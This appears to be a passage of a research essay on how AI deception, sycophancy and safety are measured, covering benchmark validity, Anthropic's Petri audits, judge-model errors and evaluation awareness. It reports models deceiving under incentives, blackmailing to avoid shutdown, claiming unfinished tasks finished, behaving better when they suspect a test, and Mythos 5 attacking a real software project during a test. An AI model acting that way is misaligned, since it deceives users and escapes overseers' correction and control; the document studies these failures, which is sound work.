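It isn't clear which column better measures deception. The increase between them is good evidence that a model's honesty depends on incentives, because the tasks are otherwise identical. The neutral rate is harder to interpret, because an agent that loses track of an update during a long task may leave a false record unintentionally. Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the agent the relevant facts, but an agent can still overlook a fact it was given. Claude Opus 5's 58.3% might therefore include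 some careless errors, but it would be very hard to explain Grok 4.5's rise of 97 points as carelessness.

Adding inducements doesn't always make a test harsher. When Xu and colleagues combined inducements in tests of Claude Opus 5, its deception rate fell from 58.7% with an incentive alone to 19.3% with all four inducements, while outright refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The model may have recognised the heavier manipulation more easily. Two research groups could both report "deception under pressure" and find opposite trends because one applied too much pressure.

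### Whether the goal matters

An example from Shi and colleagues illustrates the dispute over definitions. A chatbot tells someone that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The model might have lacked accurate information and produced a plausible sentence. It might have learned in training that people reward agreement. Or it might have the goal of keeping the user engaged, since a hopeful user stays longer. The false claim and the harm to someone who relies on it are the same in all three cases.

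Leaving intent out of the definition of deception makes sense when the purpose is to count harm. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for submitting cases that a chatbot invented, and the damage didn't depend on whether the chatbot had a goal. This broader definition also lets researchers record misleading output without first settling whether language models have beliefs or intentions.

The opposing argument is that the cause of deception determines what will fix it and how bad it could get. Shi and colleagues accept this, although they use a broad definition. If the model made the claim about the supplement because it lacked the facts, better information would probably correct it. But better information might do nothing if the claim was meant to keep the user engaged, and could even help the model mislead more convincingly. Shi and colleagues also argue that behavioural deception is limited by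 what a model learned in training, whereas strategic deception can grow with the model's abilities.

OpenAI adds a reason specific to scheming. When a model stops showing signs of scheming, an outside observer can't tell whether it has stopped or has learned to hide it better. A drop in invented citations is easier to confirm, because anyone can look the citations up.

The second argument is stronger when the claim is that a training method reduces deception, because the method has to act on whatever produces the misleading output. Evidence that a method reduces hallucinated facts gives little reason to expect the same improvement in a model that misleads for a purpose. But researchers who count an output as deceptive only if the model has a goal must show that it has one.

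Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, tried to do this without giving models any reason to deceive. They object to treating a model's answer to a neutral prompt as its honest view, a method MASK also uses, because a model might deceive people without being pressured to. They test models with logic puzzles about invented people. The model is given a list of who can contact whom and has to say whether a message could get from one person to another, so the correct answer is certain.

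Wu and colleagues calculate two scores. The *deceptive behaviour score* is the probability that a model gets a hard puzzle wrong but a simpler, related one right in the same conversation, as if it knew better. The *deceptive intention score* measures whether the errors lean in one direction. In its basic form, it is

log (probability of a correct "yes" / probability of a correct "no")

for puzzles of equal difficulty. A model that is right on 90% of the "yes" puzzles and 60% of the "no" puzzles scores log 1.5, or about 0.41, while a model with no leaning scores zero. The researchers also ask each question in reverse, to cancel out any preference for the word "yes" itself.

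They concede that neither score is enough alone, because a lopsided pattern could come from a consistent hallucination, and failing only the hard puzzles could come from guessing. They argue that high scores on both are strong evidence of deception. In most of the 16 models they tested, the two scores rose together as the puzzles got harder.

But a model could get high scores on both without any hidden goal. Suppose it loses track of long chains and assumes a connection exists. It would answer the simple puzzles correctly, fail the hard ones where a link is missing, and make nearly all its mistakes in the same direction. Both scores would also rise with difficulty, because longer chains are easier to lose track of.

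## Fifty-six benchmarks tested for whether shared labels agree

Wu and colleagues' deception scores rose together. This can happen because two scores reflect the same tendency or because researchers obtained them in a similar way. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to test several traits, each by several methods.

### A grid of traits and methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes every psychological test as a "trait-method unit" because its scores depend on the procedure as well as the trait. Suppose researchers test many models for caving and for flattery, once each with multiple-choice questions and once each with open conversations that a judge model scores. The table gives invented correlations between the four tests.

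| | Caving, multiple choice | Flattery, multiple choice | Caving, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery, multiple choice | 0.25 | | |
| Caving, conversation | 0.70 | 0.10 | |
| Flattery, conversation | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The correlations of 0.70 and 0.65 matter most because each compares two tests that measure the same trait with different methods. Both are well above zero, which is evidence of convergent validity. They are also higher than the correlations between tests that share only a method (0.25 and 0.30) or neither trait nor method (0.10), which is evidence of discriminant validity.

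If 0.70 and 0.65 swapped places with 0.25 and 0.30, models that did well on one multiple-choice test would tend to do well on the other, even though the tests are meant to measure different traits. A reviewer who had only those two tests would see a correlation of 0.70 and might conclude that caving and flattery are a single trait.

Real data often look like the swapped version. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1934 study in which schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. The courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Tests can also fail by correlating too highly with something they are supposed to differ from. In the 1930s, for example, the parts of a "social intelligence" test correlated no better with each other than with parts of an ordinary mental ability test.

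### Sorting the benchmarks by concept

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Meera Desai and colleagues adapted this approach to AI by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. A complete grid would require testing every concept with every method, and nobody has designed AI benchmarks that way. Desai and colleagues therefore asked whether benchmarks of the same concept rank the models similarly, and more similarly than benchmarks of different concepts do.

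To decide which benchmarks share a concept, the researchers first noted the phrase each benchmark's creators used for what it measures, then grouped similar phrases under one label. For example, a "content safety dataset" and a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" both became "safety detection". If an earlier evaluation project, HELM, had already categorised a benchmark, they used HELM's category. Seventeen benchmarks fell under four capability labels: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The other 39 fell under seven safety labels: refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal of harmless ones, safety detection, ethics, privacy, bias and unsafe behaviour.

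Some of these labels cover very different tests. "Unsafe behaviour" includes Perez and colleagues' test of whether a model agrees with the user's stated opinion, the only sycophancy benchmark in the study. It also includes WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for making weapons. TruthfulQA, which Shi and colleagues count as a deception benchmark, is under "knowledge". The study therefore can't show whether sycophancy tests or deception tests agree among themselves, though it can show how informative a shared label is in other areas of safety testing.

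Desai and colleagues dropped eight benchmarks before comparing rankings. On four of them, the best model scored barely higher than the median model, so there was hardly any ranking to compare. On the other four, scores depended on whether a model used the expected answer format. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, required a one-word reply, although 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers. Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52.

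### Weak agreement under the safety labels

Desai and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the remaining 48 benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Benchmarks with the same capability label correlated consistently. Correlations between benchmarks that shared a refusal, safety detection or bias label were often close to zero or negative. The average correlation within a label was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. This gap was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so older, weaker models don't explain it.

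Among the capability labels, by contrast, reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as strongly as with other reasoning tests, so the rankings give little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities.

Two benchmarks can rank models similarly even if the models pass and fail in different patterns, so Desai and colleagues also compared results question by question. For this they used the 37 benchmarks with pass/fail answers and a simple model from item response theory, a method common in educational testing:

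probability of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is an AI model's level on the trait and b is the question's difficulty. The AI model passes half the time if θ equals b, and 73% of the time if θ is one unit higher. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid 20% of the results and predicted them twice, once with a single θ per AI model for both benchmarks and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. If both benchmarks measure the same trait, separate values should hardly improve the predictions.

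They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pass receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Using separate traits raised AUC by an average of 0.012 for pairs with the same capability label and 0.032 for pairs with the same safety label. Both gains are small on a scale that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction, but the safety gain is nearly three times as large, which fits the weaker correlations.

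Separate traits helped most, by 0.062, when one benchmark tested refusal and the other over-refusal. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so the average correlation between scores on the two was −0.42. A single θ can't represent an inverse relationship, which partly explains the large gain. This result supports discriminant validity, because researchers created over-refusal tests to catch a failure that refusal tests miss.

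Some tests with the same label do agree. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models. They found a correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, so a result on one predicts the other fairly well. But the study lists five benchmarks as tests of harm refusal, and a factor analysis grouped only three of them together. It grouped Do-Not-Answer with TruthfulQA, and AdvBench with a health benchmark.

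### The effect of scoring

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three groups after their content, but the groups also match the way the benchmarks score replies.

| Group | Benchmarks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Other trained scoring models |
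| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching fixed phrases |

Eight benchmarks are too few to tell whether content or scoring produced the groups. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that the names summarise a statistical pattern and aren't necessarily validated constructs. They also can't clearly tell from their data whether there are two groups or three.

Desai and colleagues directly tested the effect of scoring on the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Their regression predicted how strongly two benchmarks correlate from whether they share a label and whether they share a format (multiple choice, short answers checked for an exact match, or free text scored by a judge model). Sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275 and sharing a label 0.138. When they reduced format to whether a judge model did the scoring, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and sharing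 a label no longer helped predict the correlation.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because label and format nearly coincide in these benchmarks. Judge models produce nine of the ten refusal scores and none of the reasoning or comprehension scores, so a cluster of refusal tests and a cluster of judge-scored tests would contain almost the same tests. The exception is a multiple-choice refusal test from SG-Bench, which clustered with other multiple-choice tests. But picking the right option from a list is a different behaviour from turning down a request, so format may not be the only reason it clustered there.

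The results on bias are more convincing. If gender bias and racial bias were distinct traits that the benchmarks measured well, gender scores from two different benchmarks should correlate better than gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the reverse. The average correlation was 0.72 higher between scores for different groups from one benchmark than between scores for the same group from different benchmarks. The schoolchildren's ratings showed the same pattern.

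Changing the scoring rule can reverse a correlation even when the models and their answers stay the same. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models' scores on R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe, with how often the same models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, they found a correlation of +0.41 when they scored R-Judge by the share of safe records a model recognised, and −0.46 when they scored it by the share of unsafe records. A model that tends to label records unsafe does well on the second score and badly on the first. Both correlations are imprecise with only 18 models, but a reviewer who wrote only "R-Judge score" could report either a positive or a negative correlation.

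### Bias, reasoning and safetywashing

Developers often use a benchmark called BBQ to test for social bias. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly.

Desai and colleagues found that rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to their survey of recent releases, BBQ was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer whose new model reasons better could therefore report progress on bias without having reduced bias. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers report it less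 often than accuracy.

Richard Ren and colleagues raised this problem more generally in the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. According to Desai and colleagues, Ren's team found that rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a score for general capability.

The 2026 data are less uniform. Desai and colleagues found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tend to correlate more with capability tests than among themselves, but only slightly. Their average absolute correlation with capability tests was 0.04 higher than with tests under other safety labels. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models looked less safe. That is presumably what a test like WMDP should show, since more knowledgeable models also know more about weapons.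 WMDP scores don't reflect only knowledge, though, because the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions. OR-Bench's over-refusal test clearly belonged with other over-refusal tests and not with capability tests.

Wang and colleagues found that R-Judge's correlation with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, also depends on the scoring rule. The correlation was 0.76 for R-Judge's usual score, F1, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model recognised. Another serious flaw of F1 is that a model can score 0.690 by calling every record unsafe. Five of the 21 models scored lower than that, even though all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

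### Agents that are safe on one test

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, May 2026) compared twelve models on four of the safety benchmarks made for agents. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target. The table gives the rates of unsafe behaviour for three of the models.

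| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. To measure agreement across all four rankings, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W. It starts by adding up each model's ranks. If every benchmark gives the same order, the totals are as spread out as they can be, and W is 1. If high ranks on some benchmarks exactly offset low ranks on others, the totals are equal and W is 0. For m rankings of n models without ties,

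W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. Li and colleagues got a W of 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94, which means that random rankings would produce at least this much agreement 94% of the time. Four random rankings have an average W of 0.25, so these benchmarks agreed less than random ones typically do. Grok's reversal on AgentDojo is an example of what pulls W down.

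This result is easy to over-interpret because the benchmarks cover different risks. An agent that refuses to help a criminal may still follow a hidden instruction, so both results can be correct. Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent are meant to measure the same thing, and the data can't show whether they do, because ten of the eleven models that completed all four benchmarks scored exactly zero on InjecAgent, which hardly ranked them. The check does show that nobody should use any one of these scores as a general safety ranking.

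With so few models, correlations are also unstable. Wang and colleagues first found that, among seven models, those that recognised more safe records on R-Judge tended to be less safe on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. In a quarter of random sets of seven drawn from the 18, the correlation was at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about what chance produces for two unrelated rankings. The larger sample isn't conclusive either, since leaving out one developer's models gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the developer.

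AgentHarm did agree with a separate test that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models after adjusting for general knowledge, though the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, using different prompts and scoring. This is the sort of convergent evidence Campbell and Fiske asked for, and it supports a claim about harmful compliance but not about safety in general.

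### When tests don't need to agree

Desai and colleagues say they don't take the weak correlations as evidence that the benchmarks are poorly constructed, because many safety concepts may have several dimensions. They add that benchmark creators often describe their concepts too vaguely for anyone to tell a bad measurement from a disagreement about definitions. Their question-by-question analysis assumes that each benchmark measures a single trait, which some probably don't.

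Whether tests should correlate depends on the kind of construct. A *reflective* construct is a common cause of its indicators. The temperature of a room determines what every thermometer in it shows, so if two thermometers disagree, at least one is wrong. A *formative* construct is made up of its indicators. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which adds up points for a newborn's heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. A baby can have a strong heartbeat and poor muscle tone, and the total is still useful because doctors care about all five signs.

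If sycophancy is reflective, some general tendency to please users produces both caving and flattery. Tests of the two should then correlate, and averaging their scores would make sense because it cancels out the peculiarities of each test. The evidence so far is against this. Scores on the four parts of syco-bench correlate only weakly, and Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning made caving less common but two other kinds of sycophancy more common.

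Safety as a whole is even less plausible as a single trait, and even one benchmark can be too broad to measure just one. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed the answers of 81 models to HarmBench. They predicted hidden results better with three separate traits, for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer text, and requests for copyrighted material, than with one. The prediction error (log-loss) was 0.258 with three traits and 0.322 with the best single-trait version.

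Even a strong correlation between two tests wouldn't prove that technique T works on both. Taller children tend to weigh more, but a diet that reduces a child's weight won't make the child shorter. Similarly, developers who work hard on safety may produce models that rarely cave or flatter, even if they used a different method to reduce each behavior. A reviewer who wants to know whether T reduces both needs test results for both from before and after T was applied.

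The alternative is to treat sycophancy or safety as formative, like the Apgar score. An average could then make sense even if the tests don't correlate, but someone would have to justify which tests it includes and how much each one counts. The Apgar score has a fixed list of five signs, each worth up to two points, but AI safety has no comparable list. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, found that only 79 explicitly based their definitions or stand-in measures on an established framework, external regulation or societal standard.

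Without agreed weights, the average depends on which tests happen to exist. The study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included five benchmarks of harm refusal and one of over-refusal. On an unweighted average of those six, a chatbot that refused every request would score 83%, and one that answered every request would score 17%. With one benchmark of each kind, both chatbots would score 50%.

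## A single misalignment score and its downward trend

A developer can avoid choosing which benchmarks to average by running one large audit on every model. Anthropic does this with an automated audit, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a judge model scores the result. In the January 2026 blog post *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, cited the scores as evidence that models had become much more aligned during 2025. "Aligned" here means roughly that a model acts as its developers intend and avoids harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) did much better than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (both May), and Opus 4.5 (November) did better still. Leike added that OpenAI's and Google's models had improved around the same time, and that GPT-5.2 was on a par with Opus 4.5.

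### From a scenario to a number

Anthropic has a private version of the audit, which is in many ways specific to its own models, and a public tool called Petri, which works on models from any developer. Both follow much the same steps:

1. Researchers write *seed instructions*, short descriptions of scenarios to explore. Leike's examples are a shopping assistant on the dark web and an AI that faces shutdown unless it harms people.
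2. An auditor model acts out each scenario with the target, the model under test. It writes the system prompt and the user's messages, invents tools and their output, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach.
3. A judge model reads the transcript and rates it separately for each behaviour on a list.
4. The researchers average each rating over all the transcripts.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports results from about 600 seeds, each run three times on every model, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both auditor and judge. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses 181 seeds, two auditors and three judges, which makes 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per model.

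*Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of part of the system card for a 2026 model called Claude Mythos Preview, puts the model's misaligned-behaviour score at about 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. This score is an average severity, not the share of conversations that went wrong. A model would average 1.4 if 40% of its transcripts got a 2 and the rest got a 1, which might mean a lot of slightly questionable replies, or if about 4% got a 10 and the rest got a 1.

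### Thirty-six ratings and no weights

Anthropic's single misalignment score in Petri is a rating called "concerning", for whether the target does something "concretely concerning or dangerous". It is not a weighted sum of scores for deception, sabotage and so on. The documentation page for Petri's *Scorer* lists 36 default ratings and no formula for combining them. They include blackmail, sycophancy and deceiving the user, but also extreme gratitude, broken tool syntax and being fun to talk to. The rough equivalent of "concerning" in the Opus 4.5 card is "misaligned behavior", which Anthropic defines as a catch-all for helping people with misuse and for undesirable actions that the model takes on its own initiative. The card lists over twenty other metrics beside it.

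The judge model therefore sets the weights implicitly as it rates each transcript. Its ratings determine whether writing fake grassroots posts for a user is a 3 or a 6, and how that compares with leaking confidential files to a journalist. The Apgar score for newborns also combines different kinds of signs, but the points for each sign are public.

Some behaviours seem to contribute little to the overall misalignment score. In the first release of Petri, in October 2025, the models that Anthropic charted scored between about 0.15 and 0.44 for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1, but below about 0.08 for deception of users and below about 0.04 for sycophancy. Most of the overall score presumably came from something else, so it could fall a long way even if a model became somewhat more deceptive or sycophantic.

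The separate sycophancy rating is also inconclusive. Opus 4.5 had the lowest sycophancy score yet on the audit. But Anthropic also had newer models write fresh replies at 260 points in real conversations where Claude models had been sycophantic, and on that test the smaller Haiku 4.5 did better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic says this is because it had trained Haiku to push back more, sometimes to the point of harshness, and had toned this down in Opus.

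### The case for one audit

Leike's comparison avoids the problem with Gemini's rankings on SycEval and ELEPHANT. Within one round of results, every model is tested with the same seeds, auditors and judges, so a difference in scores can't come from two research groups meaning different things by "misaligned". The differences are also large. In the Opus 4.5 card, the model scored over 60% lower for misaligned behaviour than Opus 4.1 on the same set of investigations.

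GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 did similarly well in Petri 2.0 with judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so Petri doesn't simply favour models from its maker, Anthropic. But Anthropic ran both models without extended reasoning, and the tie may not hold for people who use it. The models may also have reached similar results in different ways, since GPT models were the least likely to take drastic actions nobody had requested.

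Leike says that the trend fits anecdotes, users' impressions and progress on fixed tests. OpenAI also found that GPT-5 was deceptive less often than o3 in realistic conversations. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist outside Anthropic, writes that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable. Barak presents this as an intuition and thinks the improvement is too small to match the higher stakes. This evidence is less systematic than the audit, but it makes it likely that models did behave better in 2025, at least in the kinds of situation that researchers test.

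### The claim without its caveats

Leike qualified the claim by calling the audit "very imperfect" and saying that alignment research is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what today's models produce. Leike also thought that evaluation awareness had only a minor effect on the scores, but cautioned that this might not hold for other developers' models.

Three months later, Rinehart (2026) repeated the claim in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Rinehart includes Leike's admission that the metric is "not perfect", gives the full title of the post, and warns that the trend may not continue. But the article doesn't mention evaluation awareness or easy mode. Rinehart also repeats that Google and OpenAI have made progress, without mentioning that Leike couldn't say how far evaluation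 awareness affected those companies' scores.

*No, alignment isn't solved*, from the AI publication Transformer, makes the opposite selection. It quotes Leike on easy mode and on the difference between a solvable problem and a solved one, but leaves out the audit scores. Both articles quote the post accurately, but someone who read only one of them would get a lopsided idea of it.

### Lower scores from the same behaviour

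The score depends on which scenarios the researchers include. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic warns that absolute scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly bring out each behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". It added 70 seeds to the original 111, and it also keeps revising the scenarios and metrics of its private audit.

One revision to Petri shows how this can change a score. To make the tests more realistic, the researchers made opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious by placing them later in the conversation, among mundane material. Several models then took less initiative. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that this was probably because some models had not noticed the opportunities.

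Anthropic dealt with this in the Opus 4.5 card by comparing old and new models on the same investigations. The danger comes from combining scores from different publications. Sonnet 4.5 scored about 0.15 in the first Petri release, and Mythos Preview's 1.4 out of 10 converts to about 0.04 on the same scale. These scores come from different audits, so they don't establish the 70% fall they seem to show. Petri's *Customize judge* tutorial advises keeping the list of ratings fixed when comparing runs.

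Like an average over unlike studies, the overall score can also fall because one behaviour improves a lot while another gets worse. Suppose half the seeds test whether the target helps with misuse, and half test whether it does harm unprompted. If a new model scores 0.10 instead of 0.40 on the first half and 0.14 instead of 0.10 on the second, the overall score falls by about half even though unprompted harm has increased. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 had improved on both kinds of behaviour, so this probably doesn't explain its low score, but readers can tell that only from the separate ratings.

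Developers can also train against the audit. Leike writes that the scores have helped guide Anthropic's work on reducing misalignment, and Rinehart quotes Leike as calling the audit a metric "to hill-climb on", meaning one that researchers can keep trying to improve. If they keep every change that lowers the score, some of those changes will probably make the model behave better, while others will lower the score without improving its behavior.

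Leike's example of a successful fix is *agentic misalignment*, which includes blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic made training data for this problem, and the measured rate has been essentially zero since Sonnet 4.5. Later in 2026, Anthropic researchers invented new scenarios in which an AI agent's failures could plausibly do harm, ran them through Petri, and found further concerning behaviours. Models really did improve on the original tests, but those tests didn't cover everything that "agentic misalignment" might reasonably mean.

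### A judge that is 80% accurate

Errors by the judge can make two models look different when they behave equally badly. Suppose the judge only decides whether each transcript contains misbehaviour. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad transcripts that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good transcripts that it flags by mistake. On average, the researchers will then report

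expected rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models, A and B, that both misbehave half the time. The judge labels 80% of each model's transcripts correctly, yet the measured misbehavior rate is 46% for A and 60% for B. The table gives the error rates that produce these results.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
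| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected rate | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% |

The judge misses more of A's misbehaviour and wrongly flags B more often. A developer could truthfully report that the judge was equally accurate on both models, and B would still look much worse than A.

A true downward trend still appears in an imperfect judge's scores if the judge is better than chance and has the same error rates on every model. The observed change is then the true change multiplied by TPR − FPR. With the error rates for A, a true fall from 50% to 25% would appear as a fall from 46% to 31%, so the chart would understate the progress.

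Newer models may be harder to judge. Suppose both an old and a new model misbehave in 20% of transcripts, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the good transcripts from each. If it catches 90% of the old model's misbehaviour but only 60% of the new model's, the reported rate falls from 22% to 16% with no change in behaviour. Petri uses ratings from 1 to 10 rather than yes or no, but a judge that underrates one model's misbehaviour will distort an average in the same way.

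Real judges do treat models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that two kinds of judge frequently mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also cite evidence that models favour their own outputs when judging. This matters for the private audit in the Opus 4.5 card, where the only judge was another Claude model. In the card's smaller Petri comparison, which used judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, a preview version of Opus 4.5 also generally led on safety. For Mythos Preview, *Automated Behavioral Audit* reports that trends were consistent across two investigator models and that Anthropic found no sign of self-favouring bias. This is somewhat reassuring, but the models could still share a blind spot.

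Reading a sample of transcripts from each model would be a more direct check. Petri's documentation advises users to do this when they write their own ratings. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, a guide to the current version of Petri, advises them to look first at the ratings for the quality of the audit.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness could also lower the score, because a model that recognises a test may behave better. Leike accepts that this has some effect but thinks it is minor compared with the progress. Anthropic estimated the effect with white-box methods, which examine or alter a model's internal activity. It also found and removed a dataset that had caused a lot of evaluation awareness, and Leike says Opus 4.5 ended up much less aware of being tested and much less misaligned.

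Anthropic reports in the card that Opus 4.5 scored lower for evaluation awareness than Haiku 4.5, about the same as Sonnet 4.5, and higher than Opus 4.1. From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, awareness rose while the misalignment score fell by over 60%, which is the pattern we would expect if awareness were lowering the score.

The white-box evidence is a better answer to the sceptic. Anthropic concluded from it that a far less aware Opus 4.5 would still behave substantially better than Opus 4.1, and only slightly worse than it did in the audit.

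The realism changes in Petri 2.0 give this some support. The revised seeds and a filter that made the auditor rewrite implausible messages together cut awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, and the rate of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models. If awareness had been preventing much misbehaviour, some of it should have reappeared. The test is imperfect because it covers only awareness that a model puts into words, and because the less obvious bait could have hidden an increase in misbehaviour.

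Leike's estimate doesn't automatically apply to later models. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, it saw modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this finding in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the model's system card.

By November 2026, awareness of being tested appeared to be influencing more of what models did. In 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, a judge found that internal awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses these figures from Anthropic and objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the resulting change in behaviour. Without that estimate,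 nobody can tell how much of a low misalignment score in late 2026 is due to awareness.

It would be a mistake to put the 43% on the same chart as the figure for Opus 4.5, which discussed the possibility of a test in fewer than 10% of its audits. The Opus 4.5 figure measures what the model said, while the 43% measures internal awareness that affected a choice. The rise from 32% to 43% is more meaningful because Anthropic reports those two figures together as scores on one measure.

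The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, gave a related warning in December. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that AISI's pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system. These monitors are typically AI models that read an agent's actions and reasoning. The judge in an audit works in much the same way, so it may also come to miss more misbehavior.

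### Behaviour outside the scenarios

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes misbehaviour that an audit full of dangerous scenarios might miss. Its author found that Opus 4.5 often left large, loosely specified tasks unfinished and then claimed to have finished them. On a small project that involved reproducing a research paper, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so, but typically admitted this at once when asked whether it had followed all the instructions. The author found the models much more misaligned in use than their system cards suggested, and suspects that Anthropic has partly overfitted to its own metrics.

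The essay mostly describes one researcher's experience with difficult tasks that are hard to check. The researcher acknowledges that such use is unusual, and found Opus 4.6 somewhat better. The essay also reports that misleading write-ups sometimes led AI reviewers to judge unfinished work complete, and that runs that cheated could look better than runs that didn't. If the audit's judge model had the same weakness, it would miss more misbehaviour in models that are good at presenting their work.

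The critics in Transformer's article worry more about the future. Researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research told the magazine that overseeing systems much smarter than people remains the crucial unsolved problem. Their concern is compatible with a real improvement in 2025.

Anthropic's audit scores kept improving in 2026, but its estimate of the risk didn't fall with them. *Section 4a*, another part of the summary of the Mythos Preview card, quotes Anthropic as saying the model was its best-aligned so far "by a significant margin" but probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves, and an average audit score doesn't reflect that. In the card for Opus 4.8, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic still considered the risk very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview.

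Anthropic later described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on the audit, ahead of Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5. Yet in the long agent tasks Xu and colleagues used to test for deception, Opus 5 misrepresented the situation about five percentage points more often than Sonnet 5, both with and without inducements. The gap is small and the tests measure different things, but a reader who took "most aligned" to mean "least deceptive" would have expected Opus 5 to deceive less often than Sonnet 5.

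In a more serious incident in July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, by submitting malicious code to their software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

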